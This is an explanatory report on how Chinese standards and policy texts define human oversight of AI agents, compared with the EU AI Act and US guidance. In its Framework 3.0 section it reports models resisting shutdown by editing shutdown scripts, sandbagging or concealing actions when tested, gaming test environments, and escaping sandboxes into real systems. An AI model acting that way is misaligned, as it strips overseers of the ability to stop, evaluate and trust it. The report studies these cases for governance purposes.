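# Human oversight of AI agents in Chinese standards and research, compared with EU and US requirements

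## Who writes the rules for AI agents, and which of them bind

An AI agent (智能体 in Chinese) is software that takes a series of actions on its own to reach a goal set by a person, usually by calling other programs. Most agents today run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. They book travel, write and test code, and move data between company systems. Because agents take actions as well as answer questions, regulators have had to consider who monitors them and who can stop them.

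The European Union has one broad statute on AI. The United States has voluntary federal guidance, instructions to federal agencies and a patchwork of state laws. China has a fast-growing set of documents specifically about AI agents, but most of them do not bind companies.

### What an agent is, and what oversight means

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Agents (the Agent Opinions). Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) translates their definition of agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". The newsletter Sinocism, which printed the Chinese text beside a translation, has "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution".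 The second version is a little clearer because the Chinese word for "autonomous" (自主) comes before the whole list, so it most naturally applies to all five capabilities.

The agencies do not say how much autonomy a system needs to meet this definition, or whether a system without lasting memory still counts. The definition also leaves out goals and software tools, though clause 1 names tool use and long-term memory as subjects for research. This vagueness probably does little harm in a policy paper, but a mandatory standard will need a more precise definition so that companies can tell whether it covers their products.

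Suppose a user wants to be in Shanghai on Friday morning. A chatbot lists trains for the user to book, and the user can ignore the answer if the date is wrong. An agent checks the user's calendar, picks a train, opens the rail operator's app and pays with a stored card, so it may have paid for the wrong date before the user looks. Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University, makes a similar distinction in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a column in the newspaper 法治日报 on how to divide cybersecurity duties for agents. Zhao identifies an agent's two core functions as making decisions and calling other applications on its own.

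Human oversight is how people understand, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. Reading a chatbot's answer before using it is often enough, but with an agent, someone has to build in oversight before it acts or keep a way to undo the action.

### Who does what in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main internet and AI regulator, and it led the Agent Opinions. It also serves a Communist Party body under a second name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Chinese standards documents often use that name, so readers can mistake it for a separate regulator.

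The other two signatories are the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency responsible for industrial strategy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees manufacturing, telecoms and software and runs its own standards projects. From 3 to 9 December 2026, MIIT is taking comments on nine proposed mandatory standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoid robots (工业和信息化部, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). MIIT has also consulted on voluntary industry standards for agent interfaces and for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, according to DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026). That article is a repost from a company-data firm, so it is a weak source.

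The Standardization Administration of China approves projects for national standards and publishes the finished standards with its parent, the market regulator. Drafting happens in technical committees. The most important one for agents is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, whose working group on AI security is WG9. CAC sets the direction, TC260 organises the drafting, and companies and state laboratories do much of the writing. The lead drafters of the planned mandatory standard on agents are the phone operator China Mobile, a state electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency centre.

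### How much force each kind of document has

From the most binding to the least, the Chinese documents rank roughly like this:

1. Laws, which the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to better AI ethics norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. As Zhao Jingwu reads it in 法治日报, this gives lawyers a basis for working out who owes which duty. It contains no code for agents.
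2. Departmental rules (部门规章), which ministries issue by order. They bind companies and can carry warnings and limited fines.
3. GB standards. The Standardization Law forbids anyone to sell or provide a product or service that fails one.
4. Policy opinions (意见), which tell officials what to work on.
5. GB/T standards, which the state recommends. They become binding if a law or a contract refers to them.
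6. GB/Z documents, which offer technical guidance in fields where the technology is still moving.
7. Practice guides from the TC260 secretariat. The foreword in 姚, 郝 and colleagues (2026), in *网络安全标准实践指南*, describes the series as standards-related technical documents that spread knowledge of cybersecurity standards and give practical guidance.
8. Frameworks, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, which sort risks and suggest responses.
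9. Technical reports, which are research. 周, 蔡 and colleagues (2026), in *网络安全标准化技术研究报告*, wrote one on AI-driven industrial robots, and its foreword offers it as a reference for people who will write standards later.

The fourth item is awkward because an opinion from the State Council or CAC carries far more political weight than a technical standard, yet a company that ignores it breaks no law. Companies that hope for licences or state contracts will still read it closely. Under Article 16 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and rules can create penalties, so an opinion cannot set a fine.

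Press coverage also blurs the distinctions between lower-ranking documents. 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* reports the release of eight "national standards" on connecting agents to one another. The series is numbered GB/Z 185-2026, and the GB/Z prefix means that all eight are guidance documents. They cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other and call tools. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list of new rules, gives 22 May 2026 as both the publication date and the implementation date, from which people may use the guidance but are not required to.

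The main texts of 2025 and 2026 are these:

| Date | Text | Issuer | Type | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Aug 2025 | "AI+" Opinions | State Council | Policy opinion | Current policy |
| 15 Sep 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the national computer emergency centre | Framework | Published, voluntary |
| 10 Oct 2025 | Guidelines on large models in government | CAC, NDRC | Guidance to public bodies | Published |
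| 1 Jan 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Law | In force |
| 7 Jan 2026 | "AI + Manufacturing" Implementation Opinions | MIIT and seven other bodies | Policy opinion | Current policy |
| Jan 2026 | Application Guide | TC260 | Practice guide | Consultation draft; no final version on record |
| 20 Mar 2026 | AI Ethical Review Measures | Several regulators | Joint measures | Issued |
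| Mar 2026 | Report on AI-driven industrial robots | TC260 | Technical report | Published, research only |
| 10 Apr 2026 | Interim Measures on humanlike AI services | CAC and four other agencies | Departmental rule | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| 8 May 2026 | Agent Opinions | CAC, NDRC, MIIT | Policy opinion | Current policy, no commencement date |
| 19 May 2026 | AI Application Ethics and Safety Guide 1.0 | TC260 | Guidance | Published, voluntary |
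| 22 May 2026 | GB/Z 185-2026, eight parts | Market regulator and standards administration | GB/Z | Published, voluntary |
| 27 Jun 2026 | Draft mandatory standard | CAC responsible, TC260 entrusted | Planned GB | Approved project, not yet a standard |
| 1 Jul 2026 | Deployment Guide | TC260 | Practice guide | Published, voluntary |
| 29 Jul 2026 | Guide on agent interaction security | TC260 | Practice guide | Draft; comments closed 12 August |
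| Nov 2026 | Self-discipline pact on agents | 20 companies and institutes | Industry pledge | Published, voluntary |

Three of the entries are policy documents related to the Agent Opinions. The State Council (2025) issued the "AI+" Opinions to promote the use of AI across the economy, and the Agent Opinions implement them. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) implement them for factories. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) cover deployment in government offices.

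The parent policy is about growth, and an official restates its target in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026): adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar applications should pass 70 percent by 2027. The official also lists the risks of agents as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The Agent Opinions address both growth and risk, but 19 of their 38 clauses describe places to use agents, from crop advice to court paperwork, while ten (numbers 5 to 14) are under the heading on security.

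### Did the Agent Opinions become binding on 15 July 2026?

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the whole document and CAC's answers to the press. Contrary to several secondary accounts, neither the 38 clauses nor the closing section on implementation contains a commencement date or a penalty. When a reporter asked what would happen next, CAC's official spoke of supporting policies, coordination between agencies and "dynamic adjustment", but gave no date for any duties to begin.

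The wording also suggests that the document is not binding on its own. Many clauses open with verbs such as "explore", "study" and "encourage". Clause 11 reads most like regulation, with filing, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, but it has the authorities impose these "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so the legal basis has to come from outside the document. Clause 14 mentions disciplinary action, but as part of a credit-rating scheme that companies join voluntarily.

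A separate text, the Interim Measures on humanlike AI services, covers companion chatbots and similar products. CAC and four other agencies published it on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that it took effect on 15 July.

The Agent Opinions and the Interim Measures are easy to confuse because CAC, NDRC and MIIT signed both, and commentators tend to group them together. *China's new AI rules*, by the lawyer Sarah Zhao, presents the ethics, agent and humanlike texts together as developments of July 2026, although the Agent Opinions were by then two months old. If a product is both an agent and a companion, its provider must follow the Interim Measures because it is a companion, regardless of whether it can also carry out tasks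 such as booking trains.

In the meantime, a company that offers an agent to the Chinese public must still comply with the Cybersecurity Law, the data protection statutes and the 2023 rules on generative AI. Zhao notes, however, that the earlier AI rules focused on content, algorithms and data and gave little guidance on autonomous agents.

CAC has signalled that it intends to fill some of this gap. Zhao Jingwu, writing in 法治日报 on 4 December 2026, describes a national informatisation plan for the current five-year period that calls for better assessment and filing of agents. China already uses filing as a gate for generative AI services, so this may matter more than anything in the Agent Opinions. A general AI law would matter still more, but China does not have one yet. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's legislative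 plan for 2026 asked for faster work on AI legislation.

### Two drafts to watch

The Application Guide is TC260's general guide to using AI safely, and it covers human control more extensively than its modest rank suggests. The circulating version is labelled "draft for comment, v1.0-202601", and there is no sign that TC260 has finalised it. It is a separate document from the AI Application Ethics and Safety Guide 1.0, which has a similar Chinese title and which Han Kun Law Offices date to 19 May 2026.

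Work on the subject has continued at a higher rank. On 18 July 2026, WG9 members met in Shanghai and voted on moving six guidance documents on AI application security to the public comment stage, according to *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026). The documents cover broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. The Application Guide's drafters came from many of the same sectors and called their text "general provisions". This suggests that TC260 may have planned the sector documents to build on the guide, which is itself still a proposal.

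The draft mandatory standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*, would do the most to change which rules bind AI agents. The Standardization Administration (国家标准委, 2026) approved the project on 27 June 2026 under plan number 20263116-Q-252, where the Q marks a mandatory standard. The approval notice gives the drafters 18 months, until late December 2027, and requires an English edition to be produced at the same time.

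*全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026) reports the approval and calls this the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety. It says the standard will cover agent products and services for the public. An agent that a company builds for its own staff therefore seems to be excluded, but only the final text can settle that. The headline is premature because approval only allows drafting to begin, and the standard has no GB number and is not yet binding. Under the June notice, the drafters must write the text, gather comments and put it through technical review. The last recorded step is a discussion at the WG9 meeting in July.

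TC260 issues its practice guides much faster. According to Digital Policy Alert's *China* timeline, it issued the Deployment Guide, for organisations that deploy or use agents, on 1 July 2026. Four weeks later it opened a two-week consultation on how agents should interact securely, tracked in Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*. For now, Chinese companies will find practical instructions on supervising agents mostly in non-binding documents.

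Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant, launched a self-discipline pact with eight commitments on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen (崔, 2026, *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*). Clause 13 of the Agent Opinions had called for this kind of self-regulation six months earlier.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. It has no separate category for agents, but Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", which is broad enough to include them. The duties it imposes depend mostly on what a system is for. The heaviest fall on "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring (such as an agent that sorts job applicants), credit scoring and border control, as well as safety components of products such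 as machinery. The Act divides these duties between the provider, who puts a system on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally.

Human oversight is one of the Act's high-risk duties. Bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards that companies need were late, and in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and Council agreed on fixed new dates. Under that agreement, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. On paper, the EU's oversight duty and China's mandatory standard for agents could arrive within weeks of each other.

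A second EU instrument, the revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers liability for harm and treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

### The United States

Congress has passed no general AI law. The best-known federal document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. It is voluntary and predates the current generation of agents. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, issued a public request for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives 9 March as the deadline for replies. Like a Chinese technical report, a request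 for information creates no legal duties.

Two memoranda from the White House budget office (OMB), both dated 3 April 2025, bind federal agencies in the executive branch. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. The memoranda affect private companies only through contracts, when an agency passes its requirements on to a supplier. The closest Chinese counterpart is the October 2025 guidance for government offices.

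In the US, binding rules for private companies come mainly from the states. Two California laws and a general Texas AI statute took effect on 1 January 2026. California's SB 53 imposes safety and transparency duties on developers of the most advanced models, and its AB 316 limits a defence companies could raise when an AI system causes harm. Colorado passed the broadest law in 2024, postponed it to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions that applies from 1 January 2027. An executive order of December 2025 directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but it cannot repeal them. Companies have to obey each law until a court or Congress sets it aside.

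## What Chinese documents mean by keeping AI under human control

At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for AI to "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He repeated the point in Washington that September, according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026).

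The wording dates from 2021, when an expert committee under the science ministry used it in a set of ethics norms. It is easy to agree with, partly because it doesn't specify who is in control or of what. Chinese documents use the same word, 可控 (controllable), for control of a machine, of its effects on society, and of the technology. A user controls the machine by stopping an agent from paying for the wrong train. A regulator controls the agent's effects on society by ordering it off the market. A government controls the technology if it can keep the agent running after a foreign supplier withdraws.

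### The ethics texts of 2021

TC260 was the first to address the subject, in a January 2021 practice guide on the ethical risks of AI. It listed five kinds of risk, starting with loss of control (失控性风险). The guide defines this as AI's behaviour and effects going beyond what developers, manufacturers and deployers planned, understood and could control, with bad effects on social values. TC260 also asked developers to be careful with systems that can copy or improve themselves, a concern it repeated in all its later frameworks.

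The expert committee's Ethical Norms for New Generation AI followed in September 2021. Article 3(4), headed "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" (确保可控可信), focuses much more on the individual. The article says people should have full power to make their own decisions. They may choose whether to accept an AI service, and may withdraw from an interaction or halt the system at any time. It ends with the phrase that Xi later used, "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

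Under Article 3(4), the traveller in the train example would be able to refuse the agent's help, quit halfway through the booking, or switch the agent off. But the norms carry no penalty, so a company does not break the law by leaving these options out.

### Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 released the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. According to the English edition reproduced as SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), its purpose was to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) describes the approach as people-centred and aimed mainly at the private sector.

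TC260 did not yet list human control as a principle, but it included the loss of control as a possible future risk. According to The Straits Times' summary, TC260 could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

Version 2.0, of 15 September 2025, added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In its loss-of-control scenario, a sudden leap in intelligence now comes before the AI seizes resources. The Straits Times reports that an expert commentary on CAC's website linked the new principle to threats to human survival and referred to "AI breaking loose". This sense of control is very different from a user's right to leave a conversation. However, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

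Most of the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 was more practical. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a shift from a static list of risks to governance throughout a system's life. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures for the stages of that life, including logging and a way to return to an earlier version.

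Version 2.0 also defines an agent, and its definition includes the goals and tools missing from the Agent Opinions. TC260 copied this definition into the glossary of the Application Guide, so the drafters of the mandatory standard already have it.

### "Final" control in the Application Guide

Principle (f) of the January 2026 draft Application Guide is headed 以人为本，可管可控 (roughly "people first, manageable and controllable"). Under this principle, organisations should ensure that final control over AI belongs to humans (最终控制权归属于人类) and prevent AI applications from escaping human control.

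Final control lets an agent find the train, compare prices and fill in the form, provided that a person can overrule it. An agent would be of little use if people had to control every step. Clause 6.1(g) applies final control to systems that affect life and property, where organisations should plan for takeover, rollback and emergency shutdown.

The other important word is 人类, which means human beings in general, not the user (用户). An agent that its manufacturer can stop but its owner cannot would arguably satisfy principle (f). The Agent Opinions are more specific, because they give the user the final say over what an agent decides on its own.

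### What Framework 3.0 adds about agents

TC260 released version 3.0, the current edition, on 14 September 2026. CAC guided the work, and the drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's data and technology centre, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Like its predecessors, version 3.0 is voluntary. But in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products.

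The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says a new edition is needed because AI has moved from "answering questions" to "performing tasks", and its risks now reach the physical world. It also cites early signs of AI recursively improving itself, and asks whether the technology will develop at a speed and in a direction that people cannot foresee.

Principle 1.5 keeps the heading about preventing loss of control, but now addresses agents first. It calls for stronger prevention of "prominent risks such as loss of control over agent behaviour", and for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. It ends with the 2021 phrase about AI always being under human control.

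The larger change is in the list of risks. Clause 2.1.1(d) covers models that, in order to finish a task, break rules, take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside it collects cases from industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to, and edited or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on.
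- Some noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately did worse or concealed what they had done to get a better verdict.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, escaped their isolation and broke into real systems outside.

TC260 names no companies, but the last case fits the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which The Straits Times attributes to escaped OpenAI agents. TC260 concludes in the box that such behaviour calls into question whether people can control and interrupt AI in operation, and whether safety tests still work. In 2024 TC260 could not rule out loss of control, and by 2026 it had examples, which it classed under model safety alongside hallucinations and prompt injection.

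Clause 2.2.1 then gives agents their own risk category with four parts, which the train booking can illustrate. An agent with badly managed permissions might use the stored card for purchases the traveller never authorised. The agent might book Saturday because it misread the request or because an attacker replaced its goal. It might call a fake or tampered booking tool. Its long-term memory might also hold a false record of the traveller's preferences, perhaps because somebody planted it.

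Most of these are familiar security problems, and many involve an attacker. TC260's idea of losing control therefore covers both agents that an attacker has hijacked and agents that go wrong on their own. Clause 2.2.3(c) describes the worst case of the second kind, in which an agent forms the intention to attack a computer system while pursuing a legitimate task.

TC260 also gives agents the longest of the document's three appendices, a nine-page risk management framework (Appendix 2).

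### Who controls what

Xinhuanet's notice gives the guiding principle of 3.0 as 确保安全可控, "ensure safe and controllable". The phrase 安全可控 also appears in older Chinese technology policy. Article 25 of the 2015 National Security Law applies it to core network technology, critical infrastructure and important data. A 2018 TC260 standard, GB/T 36630, scores processors, operating systems and office software on the same quality. In those texts the threat is usually a supplier, often a foreign one, who could spy on customers or cut them off, rather than a machine that escapes human control.

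Chinese AI documents have inherited this usage and added to it, so a reader has to work out the meaning from each passage.

| Passage | What it covers | Who controls what |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical Norms 2021, Article 3(4) | Rights to refuse, leave and halt an AI system | A person controls a machine |
| Application Guide, 6.1(g) | Plans for takeover, rollback and shutdown | An operator controls a machine |
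| Framework 3.0, box on unexpected behaviour | Models that evade shutdown and testing | A person controls a machine |
| Framework 3.0, principle 1.1 | Prompt action on risks to the public, national security and human survival | The state controls social effects |
| Application Guide, 6.5(a) | Enough staff to watch services that can spread opinion | A provider controls social effects on the state's terms |
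| Framework 3.0, 2.1.4(c) | Foreign export controls that cut off chips, software and services | China controls its supply |
| Application Guide, 6.4(d) | Choosing computing power that is "controllable" and "sustained" | Probably, a Chinese organisation controls its supply |

The last row is a judgement call because the Application Guide doesn't explain "controllable" there. The word is more likely to be about supply, since the clause pairs it with continuity of supply and refers to a TC260 guide on AI chips. But it could just mean that an administrator can manage the servers.

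Sometimes it is even less clear what is to be controlled. When CAC announced 2.0, an official hoped for a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem" (Geopolitechs translation). A person can't stop an ecosystem the way they might stop a single AI system, so "controllable" makes sense here only if it means government steering, independence from foreign technology, or both.

Beijing has also acted on the supply meaning of control. Shortly before the Agent Opinions appeared, China's foreign investment review office blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, which makes general-purpose agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. China Policy reads this as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive.

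Efforts to control the supply of AI can conflict with efforts to control the AI itself. In clause 2.1.1(b) of 3.0, TC260 complains that the makers of closed models design the safety mechanisms alone, so outsiders cannot audit them and users cannot adjust them. Open models, which anyone can download and run, solve that problem for a Chinese company worried about foreign vendors. But TC260 acknowledges in the same clause that users can remove the safeguards from open models and that no one can send a fix to every copy.

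A domestic model doesn't necessarily do what people tell it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is about as controllable as a model can be for China if "controllable" refers to supply. Yet in August 2026 it got around a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

### The definition in the technical standards

Engineers define controllability more narrowly. ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard for AI terms, defines it as the property of an AI system that lets "a human or another external agent" intervene in how the system functions. GB/T 41867, the 2022 Chinese standard for AI terms, defines it in almost the same way.

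The two standards also agree on what an AI system is. The glossary of the Application Guide reproduces the definition in GB/T 41867, which describes an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans define. This is very nearly a Chinese translation of the ISO text. In terms of vocabulary, then, China has no separate concept of control.

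The shared definition is weak, though, because it requires only that intervention be possible. An agent with a stop button meets it even if the agent finishes its work before anyone can reach the button. The "external agent" also need not be a person. An AI agent supervised only by other software would count as controllable under both standards, but it would seem to fail principle (f), which reserves final control to humans. If the mandatory standard uses this definition, it will also have to specify who may intervene and how fast the agent must respond.

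The standards also define autonomy narrowly. Under ISO/IEC 22989, an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended field of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The train-booking agent does neither. In Chinese policy texts, autonomous (自主) has the weaker meaning that the agent chooses its own steps, so the same documents can call for agents that are both autonomous and controllable without contradiction.

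### What oversight is for in the EU and the US

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights" from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

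Suppose an employer uses an agent to sort job applications, and the agent marks down women because the employer prefers to hire men. The agent does what the employer wants and stops when told to, so it is controllable under GB/T 41867, and humans hold final control of it in the sense of principle (f). Oversight would still have failed under Article 14(2), because it did not protect the women's right to equal treatment. TC260 lists bias and discrimination in clause 2.1.2(b) of 3.0, but as a defect of algorithms, not as something human control is meant to prevent.

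An agent that copied itself to another server would seriously concern TC260 even if it harmed nobody. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is less relevant to such a case because it applies only to high-risk systems and focuses on risks to health, safety and rights. The EU deals with loss of control mainly through its separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

Under Article 14, the overseer is someone who works for or with the deployer, in this case the employer's recruiter. So Article 14, too, protects the job applicant through the recruiter's control without giving the applicant any control.

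NIST's AI Risk Management Framework mostly leaves the purpose of human oversight to each organisation. It considers harm to people, organisations and wider ecosystems, and describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which include safety, security and fairness but not controllability. Under item MAP 3.5, organisations should define, assess and document their processes for human oversight in line with their own policies. A bank and a hospital could both follow the framework and oversee their agents for quite different reasons. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989, so American and Chinese engineers share at least some vocabulary.

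### Does the Chinese principle protect order more than the person?

Many Western readers suspect that "human control" in China means control by the authorities, and there is evidence for this. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open models, but alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. For example, clause 6.5(a) of the Application Guide, which applies to services that can spread opinion, calls for monitoring staff to keep content within the rules. These staff would not notice if an agent made a mistake such as booking the wrong train ticket.

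China's provisions on AI content and on human control differ in legal force, which matters more than their wording. The duties to keep unlawful content out of AI output are in binding rules, including the 2023 measures on generative AI, which also require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The broad right to halt an AI system at any time, however, is in the 2021 ethics norms, which are not legally binding.

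The Chinese reply is that public order helps keep people safe, so the contrast is false. Principle 1.1 of 3.0 lists the public's lawful rights and interests first among the interests TC260 wants to protect, ahead of the public interest, national security and human survival. The risk list also includes harms to individuals, such as false statements about them and emotional dependence on companion robots. Wen Yuheng makes the related argument in China Daily that innovation without safety could become "a potentially destructive force". On this view, a state that holds companies to safety rules is acting in their users' interest.

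Chinese law also gives individuals some binding rights over automated decisions. When such a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets that person demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not give the affected person this power.

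So the objection goes too far if it means that the person is missing from the Chinese texts. It is stronger where the user and the state want different things. If a user tells an agent to collect complaints about a local official and post them widely, the user's control over the agent conflicts with the provider's content duties. Principle (f) cannot resolve this conflict, because the user and the censor are both human. In practice the content rule prevails because it is binding. An EU user in a similar dispute could at least appeal to freedom of expression, one of the fundamental rights that Article 14(2) aims to protect.

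How well these controls work will depend on enforcement, and officials concede gaps. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of CAC's data and technology centre says that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says the intended remedy is self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties and spot checks by regulators; users have no formal role in these checks.

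### Chinese scholars on meaningful human control

Campaigners began using the phrase "meaningful human control" around 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in 2018. They set two conditions, neither of which a stop button alone meets: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must trace back to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

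In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China called the phrase rather general and asked for clarification. Its 2022 paper proposed banning only "unacceptable" weapons with five features, which include operating without human control for the whole mission and being impossible to shut off. A weapon with a working off switch would therefore fall outside the ban, even if its operator understood little about how it worked.

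Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has argued that humans should keep control of AI because machines cannot bear responsibility. Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that current AI systems process information without real understanding, so people should not trust them as responsible agents in decisions. In Zeng's view, humans must always make the final decision on nuclear weapons. By this reasoning, even a very capable system would need a person responsible for it as long as it could not answer for its own actions.

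The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, worries about AI that no longer accepts human control. In a 2018 essay on the near and distant dangers of AI, Zhao identifies self-awareness as the deepest risk and warns against modelling machines on human desires, because humans are a poor example of restraint. Zhao proposes a "Gödel bomb", a self-destruct program that an AI would set off by trying to remove it. No person would need to activate this safeguard, but it would have to work the first time.

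Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the same academy, led a team that put human supervision and control among the general principles of a model AI law.

In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject the view of AI as a tool. They think this view hides how very advanced systems would change human life, and they want a relationship between people and AI that resembles a contract. Software would monitor "ethical frictions" between people and machines in real time and suspend any conflict that arose. A logic with four truth values, instead of the usual true and false, would keep the question open until people had deliberated on it. In this way humanity would keep its "ultimate decision-making authority", a phrase close to the language of principle (f).

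This is philosophy, but it is connected to the people who write the standards through Fan Kefeng, one of the report's expert advisers, who works at the electronics standards institute listed first among the Application Guide's drafters. The proposal also has a practical weakness, because people deliberate only on the conflicts that the software detects and passes on. The models described in TC260's box had learned to conceal what they were doing, so the proposal would need some way to find conflicts that a model conceals.

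## Which decisions an agent may take alone

A person with final control of an agent may still let it make dozens of smaller decisions on the way to a result. Unlike principle (f) of the Application Guide, clause 6 of the Agent Opinions outlines which of these decisions the agent may take alone. The clause has no obvious counterpart in EU or US law.

### Clause 6 and its three classes

In Geopolitechs' translation, clause 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions "reserved exclusively for users", those "requiring user authorization" and those the agent takes autonomously. It also calls for clarity about the permissions each class needs. The agencies give no examples. In the train booking, the agent could probably compare timetables alone, would need authorisation to charge the stored card, and might have to leave a face scan at payment to the traveller.

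The scheme is subject to law, social morality and ethics, so a user's authorisation does not make an unlawful purchase acceptable. The agent must stay within what the user has authorised, and the user keeps "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority" over whatever the agent decides by itself.

Under that limit on scope, even an agent that decides alone is acting on some authorisation, because somebody gave it the task. An authorised decision therefore differs from an autonomous one in how specific the user's consent was. Buying a ticket is an authorised decision if the traveller agreed to that particular ticket, and an autonomous one if the traveller only asked to be in Shanghai by Friday.

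Clause 6 calls for limits on which decisions an agent may take alone but doesn't specify who should set them. For now, product teams mostly do. The drafters of the mandatory standard could instead set limits for all consumer agents, regulators could set them for their own sectors, or companies could let each user choose them in settings.

It is also unclear how general an authorisation can be. Xu Ke, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics, said at a seminar covered in Global Times' *科技观察：“端侧智能体”将走向何方* (2026) that the vast majority of users don't know what they have authorised an agent to do, or what could follow from it. If ticking one box at installation authorises every later payment, hardly any decision will need separate authorisation in practice.

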